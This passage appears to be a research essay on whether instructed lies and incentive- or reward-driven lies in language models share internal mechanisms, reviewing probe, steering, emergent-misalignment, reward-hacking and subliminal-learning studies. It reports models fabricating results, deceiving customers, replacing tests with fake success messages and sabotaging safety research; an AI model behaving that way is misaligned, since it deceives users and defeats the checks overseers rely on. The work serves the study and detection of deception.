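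Luikham studied fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out a relevant truth). Luikham labeled the instructed replies according to the instruction the model received, regardless of what it wrote. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, labeled the replies in the incentive set. A person who rated 120 replies agreed with GPT-4.1 mini 85% of the time on whether a reply was a fabrication and 82% of the time on whether it was an omission.

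Luikham trained probes at several of the network's 80 layers and got the best results at layer 35. The scores below are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of a probe's accuracy on honest replies and its accuracy on deceptive ones, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
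| Incentive-prompted replies | Instructed replies | 0.980 |
| Incentive-prompted replies | Incentive-prompted replies | 0.934 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Incentive-prompted replies | 0.893 |

The last row shows the best result of any instructed probe on incentive-prompted lies, and it depended heavily on the layer. In one run, the same kind of probe scored 0.500 at layers 20 and 25 and 0.638 at layer 30. A score of exactly 0.500 usually means that a probe gave every reply the same label. The cutoff may have been wrong for the new prompts, in which case the signal could still have been present at those layers.

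Probes for the type of deception transferred much worse in that direction. When trained on instructed replies and tested on incentive-prompted ones, they correctly classified 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. Random guessing among the three labels would have caught about a third of the fabrications. In the opposite direction, the probes correctly classified all the fabrications, 92.0% of the omissions and 94.0% of the honest replies.

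Luikham suggests that incentive-prompted lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed lies. The noisier labels in the incentive set may also have kept the probes from relying on quirks of that set. Both explanations are compatible with a signal shared by the two kinds of lies, and also with a probe trained on instructed lies that mostly detects the instruction to lie.

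### What the directions have in common

Luikham also computed a deception direction for each setting from differences in average activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each layer has 8,192 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011.

In the replies, at layer 35, the instructed and incentive directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, which Luikham takes as evidence of a shared component. Based on the squared cosines, that component accounts for about 27% of each direction's squared length for fabrication and about 19% for omission. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008.

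The overlap in the replies is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because Luikham collected these activations by running the model over finished replies. If the activations encode that a sentence contradicts the system prompt, they would do so whether an order or an incentive led to the lie. Some of the shared component may therefore be an effect of the lie rather than part of what caused it.

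### What steering changed

Steering gives more direct evidence about causes. Luikham added each direction to the activations at every token in layers 19 to 32, and the judge scored the new replies for deception from 0 to 100. Directions taken at the last token of the prompt gave the best results. In the table, −1 means steering away from deception and +1 means steering towards it. For instructed prompts, the model was initially told to deceive in the −1 columns and to be honest in the +1 columns.

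| Prompts and type of deception | Score without steering | Instructed direction, −1 | Instructed direction, +1 | Incentive direction, −1 | Incentive direction, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 (deceive), 0.0 (honest) | 6.9 | 78.3 | 37.8 | 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 (deceive), 1.1 (honest) | 14.3 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 80.9 |

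The instructed and incentive directions both worked in both settings. Luikham concludes that the instructed directions generally worked better. This is clear for fabrication, where the instructed direction produced far more fabrication on incentive prompts than the incentive direction did. For omission, however, the incentive direction worked slightly better on incentive prompts, and the two directions were about equally good at making a model omit things when it was told to be honest.

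Random directions barely changed the average scores. At a strength of +1, six of them left fabrication on incentive prompts between 3.9 and 7.3. Individual replies were less stable. Luikham took the few incentive prompts on which the model had fabricated without steering and counted how many replies became honest with steering. The instructed direction made 96.55% of them honest and the incentive direction 86.2%, but random directions also made 35% honest. Apparently, almost any disturbance could turn many of these lies into honest replies.

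The directions taken from the replies, which overlapped much more, were worse for steering and did more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Without steering, the model's perplexity on such text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 4.81. Steering away from deception raised it to between 7.3 and 8.5 with directions from the end of the prompt, and to between 14 and 65 with directions from the replies.

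### Two perpendicular directions with one effect

It may seem that two nearly perpendicular directions must belong to different mechanisms. But suppose that a single gate later in the network responds to a weighted sum of the activations, $g = w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. Steering with a direction $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes $g$ by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, so any direction with some component along $w$ will move the gate. Write the two steering directions as

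$$v_1 = a\,w + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_1, \qquad v_2 = a\,w + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ hold whatever is peculiar to each setting and are perpendicular to $w$ and to each other. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is then $a^2$. A cosine of 0.052 gives $a \approx 0.23$, so each direction would move the gate by 23% as much as a push straight along $w$. For omission, where the cosine is 0.008, the figure is about 9%. If the gate is sensitive enough, this could produce every result in the steering table.

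Two separate gates could produce the same results if each direction opened its own gate and either gate was enough to cause a lie. Steering shows that each direction can raise and lower lying in both settings, but not whether the two directions act through the same component. It is therefore better evidence that they play the same causal role than that they share a component. A direction's effect under steering may also differ from its effect when nobody intervenes.

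The toy graph for false reports offers one way to reconcile the cosines. At the end of the prompt, the two directions might carry different cues, an order and an incentive, that both feed one gate. The network's activity in the two cases might then become more alike after the gate. I find this the most natural reading, but the evidence for it is thin. Luikham gives the near-zero cosines for layer 35, above the steered layers, so the steering directions may have overlapped more. The false text could also explain the greater similarity in the replies.

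Activation swaps, the usual test of a causal abstraction, could help decide whether instructed and uninstructed deception work the same way. Researchers could steer the model with each deception direction and record what changes a few layers later. If restoring one small set of activations to its original values cancelled both effects, the two directions would probably be acting through a common part of the model. If cancelling each effect required restoring a different set, they would be acting through different parts.

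The last token of incentive prompts was a poor place for probes but a good source of steering directions, probably because a small average difference can be hard to detect in any single case when scenarios differ in so many other ways. Averaging over many examples makes the difference detectable, and rescaling it to a standard length makes it strong enough to change the reply.

### How much depends on the wording of the order

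A probe for instructed lies has to distinguish prompts that contain one instruction from prompts that contain another, and it could do this perfectly by detecting traces of the word "deceptively". This is a real possibility because the labels came from the instructions themselves, and the instructed probes scored 1.000 on instructed replies at every layer reported, from 20 to 40.

The comparison groups also differ. Luikham ran each instructed scenario with an instruction to be honest and with instructions to deceive, so the scenario cancels out of the instructed direction. Each incentive prompt produced only one reply, either honest or deceptive, because the model always chose its most probable next word. The honest and deceptive replies therefore came from different scenarios, and the incentive direction may partly represent the topics on which this model tends to lie.

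In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying the wording of the paired honest and deceptive instructions, the facts in the replies, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

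Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. This last figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing the results on that dataset. On lies told under pressure about known facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

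Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, and that developers should choose a probe for the kind of deception they most want to catch. If two orders to deceive can produce probes that behave very differently, as in their results, then the gap between an order and an incentive in Luikham's results may have little to do with the presence of an order. To show that orders themselves matter, researchers would need to test many wordings of both orders and incentives, and find that the probes differ more between the two groups than within them.

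### Readable signals that do not drive the answer

Even if a probe worked equally well on instructed and uninstructed lies, that wouldn't establish a shared mechanism, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses this information when it is instructed to lie. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly when judging factual statements true or false, and a probe decoded the correct answer from its activations.

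They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the 16,384 features once by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those with the most influence on the answer.

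Tiwari and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing features. Removing features that were high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The probe-only features affected the probe's own reading more than the shared features did.

The shared features seem to support the answer "True" and should not be called a deception gate. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model didn't become more accurate. Removing a gate for lying should affect both kinds of false answer, "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The features therefore seem closer to the model's estimate of the truth, or to its choice of word, than to a mechanism that controls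 whether the model deceives.

Luikham's 0.980 is therefore encouraging for someone who wants a detector, but it is weak evidence about shared causes. The steering results are better evidence, although Luikham didn't check whether the directions affected a decision to deceive or just made certain kinds of sentence more likely.

### Lies that take shape during a task

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied deception by a model that was neither told to deceive nor given a stated incentive to. They gave Qwen3-14B, acting as a multi-step agent, tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent sometimes reported the failure and sometimes invented a result.

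For each run, Li and colleagues found the first step that revealed whether the model would deceive, and trained a detector only on activations from before that step. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, the detector's AUROC was 0.894. It was still 0.904 when they also left out the last seven steps before the revealing one. At the start of a run, detectors were close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.512, which rose to 0.800 when they were given ten steps. The detectors weren't retrained for these early steps, which may explain part of the weakness.

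This fits Luikham's finding that probes picked up almost no signal at the end of an incentive prompt but a good deal in the reply. An uninstructed lie may develop as the model works, whereas an instruction to lie is present before the model writes its first word. If so, the early part of the mechanism would differ. But Li and colleagues used activations from text the agent had already written, so their detector may have responded to signs that the agent was struggling, before it was heading towards deception.

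They also steered runs that the detector flagged, and 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs became honest. Random directions turned 35% of Luikham's fabrications honest, so a figure like this is weak evidence about a particular direction without a comparison with random ones. Still, in both experiments, a direction computed from honest and deceptive examples could reduce lies that nobody had asked for.

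### How often models lie with and without an order

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares how often models lie in the two settings. Eighteen models played customer-service agents in 112 cases, such as one where the company would prefer not to pay a refund it owes. Before each conversation, the model had to answer a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The study counted a lie only if the model had answered correctly, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation.

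When customers started out distrustful, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases under a business incentive and in 87.50% under an order to deceive. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 53.12% and 85.94%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't lie in either setting. The average across all the models was about 24% with the incentive and 69% with the order. The instructed prompt also gave the agent a deceptive role and worked examples, so the order alone may not explain the whole difference.

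A large difference in rates is compatible with a single mechanism. Either two gates or one gate that responds strongly to an order and weakly to an incentive would produce Gemini's numbers. The rates do show that the parts upstream of any shared gate respond very differently to the two cues, and that this varies from model to model. How often a model lies on request is therefore a poor guide to how often it will lie without being asked.

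The study examined the internals of two of the models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only for explicitly instructed deception. A readout of whether the customer was entitled to the remedy was similar under honest and deceptive prompts while the model processed the customer's question. The readout then dropped under the deceptive prompt, just as the model began its answer. This could mean that the model represented the correct answer until then and suppressed it. But the readout compares how strongly the model favours "yes" and "no", so the drop may only reflect the answer it was about to give.

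Detectors also tend to do better on requested lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found that a lie detector caught prompted lies far better than unprompted ones, although the lies it missed were subtle. However, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) found that probes trained mainly on falsehoods evident from the conversation also caught most false denials by models trained to have a hidden goal.

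### The missing comparison with rewarded lies

None of these experiments tests the pair of cases in the original puzzle. Luikham used the same weights throughout, so that experiment compares two prompts rather than two training histories.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that tested their code. Nobody told the models to cheat. At first the models replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, earned little reward, and finally learned to replace the tests with a line that printed a success message.

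Wu and Tang measured three directions throughout this training, for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They got each direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. One deception pair, for instance, contrasted hiding one's true intentions with being open about them. As cheating spread, activations moved strongly along the shortcut direction but only modestly along the deception direction, where cheating and honest attempts overlapped considerably. In their review of related work, Bottman and Oblomkov describe a similar finding by Taufeeque and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, general deception probes were much worse at detecting cheating in code than probes trained for that task.

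We can't yet conclude that rewarded cheating and instructed lying use different mechanisms. Wu and Tang took their deception direction from sentences about deceiving, not from lies told under orders, and Natarajan and colleagues showed how much such choices matter. Printing a success message to fool a test program may also not be deception, since nobody needs to believe anything. Under the functional definition, it would be deception only if misinforming someone helped to earn the reward.

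Wu and Tang also re-extracted the three directions after training and found cosines of at least 0.99 with the originals, so the way the models represented these sentences had hardly changed. This is useful for anyone who wants to keep using an old probe, but it doesn't show that the parts that produced the cheating existed before training. Training could leave a network's representation of deception intact while creating a new route from "the tests are editable" to a fake success message.

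The closest thing to a direct comparison is still the probe built from the contrast between answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether the assistant is a helpful AI. It worked on a model with an implanted habit, whose prompt did not tell it to deceive, but failed on the separate, reward-trained models of Wen and colleagues.

No published study seems to directly compare instructed deception with reward-trained deception, either in one model or in two models from the same base. Researchers could do this by taking a model that reviews code honestly and training a copy of it with a reward for unrefuted verdicts. They could then test both models with and without an order to deceive, using the same buggy programs and the same judge for every reply. The important test would be to find the components that produce the lie in the original model under an order, then disable them in the trained copy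 when it has no order. If the copy started to report bugs again, the two lies would depend on some of the same components.

For the test to be convincing, researchers would need to try several wordings of the order and compare the results with those from disabling random components. They would also have to check that the trained copy still registers the bugs, as Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models still distinguished true claims from false ones. If the copy no longer registers the bugs, there might be no concealment to compare.

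### The grain at which the lies match

The best-supported match so far is between instructed and incentive-prompted lies in one 70-billion-parameter model. Directions found inside the model in either setting can make its replies more or less misleading in the other. The match is coarse, since it describes both settings with a single variable for whether a reply is misleading.

The match becomes doubtful once the description includes more detail. A graph that also represents which type of deception the model is using would have to account for why probes trained on instructed deception missed most incentive-prompted fabrications. A graph that represents the cues would have to represent the instruction and the incentive separately, since their directions were almost perpendicular at the end of the prompt. There may be a single gate between the cues and the reply, but nobody has yet done the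 swaps that would locate it. Even the coarse match is a conjecture for rewarded lies.

The puzzle can remain despite this uncertainty, because it only requires two networks that match at some level of description at which people want to count mechanisms, even if they differ in detail. An engineer who controls both kinds of lie with one steering direction can still ask whether there is one mechanism or two. But a coarse match leaves many internal differences undescribed, and some of them may depend on how each mechanism arose.

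## Whether origin predicts anything that present structure does not

Two gates that match in every swap researchers have tried may still differ in ways nobody has looked for, and their histories might give a clue to those differences. This is weaker than the claim that their histories make them two mechanisms, but the two are easy to confuse.

Once all of a network's weights are known, its training history adds nothing to a prediction of its behavior. But researchers can't work from all the weights. They predict from a much smaller set of measurements, such as a causal graph, probe scores and the results of swaps, and history may improve those predictions.

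Suppose researchers find a gate for false reports in a new model and have tested it only on code. Suppose also that in earlier models, 70% of the gates that developed under a reward for unrefuted verdicts also opened on legal claims that nobody could check, compared with 20% of the gates that developed from obeying orders. If the two histories are equally common, the researchers should put the chance that the new gate opens on such claims at 45% before they learn its history, and at 70% or 20% afterwards. Once they have tested the gate on those claims, they no longer need its history to predict whether it opens on them.

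The *evidential* claim is that a mechanism's history is evidence about present structure we haven't measured, as in this example. The *training* claim is that history helps predict what further training will do to a mechanism. The *constitutive* claim, which the selection and descent views share, is that history is part of what makes something the mechanism it is. Experiments can test the evidential and training claims.

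### Insecure code, with and without a request

One way to vary a model's history is to keep the answers in its training data and change the requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. One model learned from examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code that users had not asked for and did not warn them. Another learned from the same code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The first model began to give malicious and dishonest answers on topics unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The second model behaved normally on the same questions.

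Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method called *Inoculation Prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they add a line to each training example asking for the trait they don't want the model to learn, and they leave the line out at test time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered new questions in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals.

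The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code. The inoculated models still showed the narrow habit they had learned, even without the line. A line about the model's code often having subtle errors also reduced the misalignment from insecure code, but a version that didn't mention errors did not, so the content of the line mattered.

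### Cheating with permission

Reinforcement learning gives a closer comparison with the rewarded code reviewer. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, such as by writing a program that exits before the tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to do this on coding tasks. The models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, as Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs*. Dubiński and colleagues report that when the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

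Jose and Stastny got a similar result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was the easiest way to earn reward. They scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Five models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on average. Models told during training that reward hacking was "aligned behavior in this case" also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

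The effect may depend on the model or the details of training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with other open models. Their models reliably learned to cheat but didn't reliably become misaligned. They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six prompts, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. In reply to a reader's question, they agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

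Where permission does make a difference, it creates a difficulty for both historical views. The models trained with and without permission start from the same base model and earn the reward through the same effect, passing the tests. Millikan's rule describes a function by the most general principle behind its success, so by that rule the two habits of cheating have the same function. The content of the prompt while the model was earning the reward predicts the wider misbehaviour, but neither view normally uses it to count mechanisms. A defender of the selection view could describe the functions more narrowly, as cheating with permission and cheating without it, but would need a reason for the narrower description other than the result it is meant to explain.

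Permission may also change what a model tries during training, since inoculation can speed up reward hacking. The insecure-code experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the answers are fixed in advance.

### How history tells researchers where to look

Defenders of the causal-role view have a good reply to these experiments. Training with a request changes the weights differently from training without one, so the models already differ in present structure before anyone asks them an unrelated question.

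Tan and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a request makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. When a model learns to imitate a text, the update raises the score of the next word with a strength proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 without the request and 0.95 with it, the strength is proportional to 0.98 without the request and 0.05 with it. The model trained with the request has much less to learn, and some of what it does learn may depend on the request being there.

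Dubiński and colleagues found signs of this dependence. GPT-4.1 models that had learned from requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a note said the answers were for a class, 7.1% of them were misaligned. Models that had learned from secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

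In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip.

These differences are all in the present weights, as the causal-role view implies. But a researcher who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing. This is good evidence for the evidential claim, because knowing the training data helps a researcher choose which of the many possible inputs to test.

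Even so, history predicts a model's behavior imperfectly. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, even the opposite prompt, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could bring out the Hitler persona. Some models were much more prone to this than others with the same kind of history.

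They also tested a model trained to lie on instruction. They prompted GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully", then fine-tuned it on 6,000 of these lies with the prompt still in place. When they later used the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to non-trivia questions were misaligned. None were when the prompt instead asked for correct trivia answers. This shows that training a model to lie on request can also affect its other answers, but the experiment did not include a comparable model trained with rewards.

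### The same training after different pasts

In principle, a model's past affects further training only through its current weights and the running averages of past updates that many training methods keep. Developers can reset or copy these averages. The training claim is therefore about what researchers can predict without understanding the weights.

Tan and colleagues taught a small model to answer in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" in every example. Because the model already associated Bob with Spanish, the line worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A second persona, Alice, which the model had learned to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect.

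Jose and Stastny tested whether training a model on documents could influence the effects of its later training. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. Neither the documents alone nor reward hacking alone substantially changed how often the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices, but when the model learned to hack after training on the documents, it became markedly more consequentialist. Someone who knew which models had trained on the documents could have predicted this difference before the models learned to hack, while someone who had measured only their moral reasoning would have missed it. A defender of causal roles can reply that other measurements would also have helped, such as asking each model what reward hackers tend to believe.

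A larger set of 56,000 documents, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, had a less predictable effect. The model trained on them spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. Jose and Stastny hoped this would protect the model as inoculation does. After it learned to hack, however, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every run without the documents.

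Here the model's stated beliefs were misleading, but so was its history, even though the researchers knew exactly what it had been trained on. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour. The model had also become somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to hack, so the measurements did contain a warning.

Sometimes a simple measurement makes the history unnecessary. Someone who knew the current success rate and rewards of Bottman and Oblomkov's models could have predicted fairly well that they would stay honest, without knowing about the earlier phase of generous rewards.

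### Traits that pass through numbers

Some surprising evidence about ancestry comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup. A "teacher" model receives a prompt describing it as obsessed with cats, then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" trained only on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the numbers contain no reference to them. In the original experiments, the preference transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

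A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that made it like cats. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, and

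$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly along it, even if the outputs are about something else. But the calculation uses only the present weights. A student that got exactly the weights $\theta_0$ from a random number generator would learn in the same way, although it had no common ancestor with the teacher.

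Later work found that common ancestry isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on numbers and measured how much more likely each student became to name the teacher's favourite animal. They compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the results for their Pythia models.

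| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common origin was clearly informative here, but in a second family, OLMo, models with the same training text and different starting weights had a larger median increase (3.4 points) than models with the same starting weights and different text (2.1 points). The advantage of a common origin also became unreliable when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher from the student's base model.

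*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on present structure. A trait can pass from teacher to student through numbers only if both networks have similar internal structures linking the trait to the choice of numbers, and networks usually have to start out alike to develop this similarity. On this account, ancestry matters because it makes the similarity likely. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity can also arise in other ways, or that some traits need less of it.

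Tang and colleagues found that teachers made from one intermediate version of a Pythia model influenced later versions more than they influenced that version itself, so even identical starting weights don't guarantee the strongest effect. They could predict most of the variation between versions by multiplying a teacher score by a student score and correcting for how close together the versions were in training. How readily a student learns from numbers therefore depends partly on its present properties, whichever teacher it has.

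Testing whether ancestry adds anything beyond present similarity would be hard, because it requires unrelated models whose weights are as similar as those of relatives. No known result needs a separate effect of ancestry to explain it, and it is hard to see how such an effect could work, since a student model's updates depend only on its weights, the training data and the training method.

Subliminal learning also makes it harder to separate instruction from training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that a teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. An instruction to one model can therefore become a lasting change in another model's weights.

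### Extrapolating from relatives

Biologists use ancestry to predict features of organs they haven't examined. Results from mouse hearts are a reasonable guide to the human heart because both species inherited many details from a common ancestor, including some that make no difference to pumping blood. When two organs are merely analogous, we can expect them to share what their common task requires, but not much else. Insect and bird wings both produce lift, but we can infer little about the muscles or nerves of one from the other. Activities can also be homologous, and biologists can compare them by how their parts depend on one another, much as anatomists compare bones by position and connections.

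Golechha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the problem. They expect a model organism's internal representations to roughly match those of the dangerous model it stands for if the two were trained in roughly the same way. By this reasoning, if a deployed model learned to mislead through reward, a model trained to lie through reward is a better stand-in for it than a model instructed to lie.

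However, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Tangled Multilayered Web* (2013) warns that homologous behaviours are only a loose guide to the neural circuits behind them. Neurons can change their functions during evolution, so two species may inherit the same behaviour but produce it with different neurons. Different behaviours can also share some homologous neurons. Similarly, two models that inherited the habit of approving buggy code may not have inherited the same gate. Evidence that the gates descend from one component would be a better reason to expect a repair for one to work on the other, but researchers would still have to test the repair.

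### A matched pair

A direct test would compare two models that match on every causal role researchers can measure, where one was instructed to lie in the past and the other was rewarded for lying. Both could start as copies of a model that reviews code honestly.

1. For the instructed history, researchers order the model to lie about bugs, collect its lies, delete the orders and fine-tune one copy to imitate the lies.
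2. For the rewarded history, they give another copy rewards for unrefuted verdicts and never order it to lie.
3. As a control, they fine-tune a third copy to imitate the rewarded copy's lies. This helps to separate the effect of orders from the effect of learning by imitation.
4. They repeat all this with many random seeds, and keep pairs that lie equally often on new programs and respond alike to the same probes, swaps and steering.
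5. They compare the matched models in new situations, such as legal questions, users who already know about the bug, and prompts that resemble each model's training.
6. They give both models identical further training, for example rewards for honest reports on sorting programs, and measure how quickly the lies disappear and whether they return.

The researchers should choose the measurements and the tolerance for a match before they see how the models generalise. Otherwise they could explain away any difference by saying that the pair had never matched. They would also need many runs. With four runs of one kind and five of another, there are only 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of those sizes, so Jose and Stastny's test could not give a p-value below about 0.008, even if every run in one group scored higher than every run in the other.

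| Position | If the pair behaves alike | If the pair behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | One mechanism | The measurements missed a difference in roles |
| Selection history | Two mechanisms, if their selected functions differ | Two, perhaps with differences that reflect those functions |
| Descent | One, if both gates come from the same ancestral gate | Still one in that case, but in two different states |
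| Purpose of the classification | One for predicting these results | Two for predicting them, but perhaps one for detecting lies |

If the match covers every relevant role, the causal-role view predicts that the models will behave alike in the new situations. Its prediction for further training is less definite, because parts that play the same role now may change at different rates. Someone who thinks that selected functions are a good guide to behaviour would expect the rewarded copy to lie wherever false claims can go unrefuted, and the instructed copy to lie more when a prompt resembles an order. The descent view gives some reason to expect similar responses to further training if the gates came from one component of the base model, regardless of how the lying began.

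A difference between the models would support the evidential or training claim if it appeared repeatedly and depended on the type of history. If many well-matched pairs showed no difference, history would add little to those measurements. Neither result would settle the constitutive claim. A defender of causal roles could attribute any difference to an unmeasured part of the present structure, and a defender of selection could say that different functions needn't produce different behaviour.

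Even if the two models had exactly the same weights, there could still be two mechanisms on the selection view and one on the causal-role view, and no experiment on the models could show which view is right. Similarly, no test of the paper and ink could distinguish a perfectly forged banknote from a real one, but the forgery would still be counterfeit because of who printed it. That origin matters to a court, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a vending machine will accept the note.
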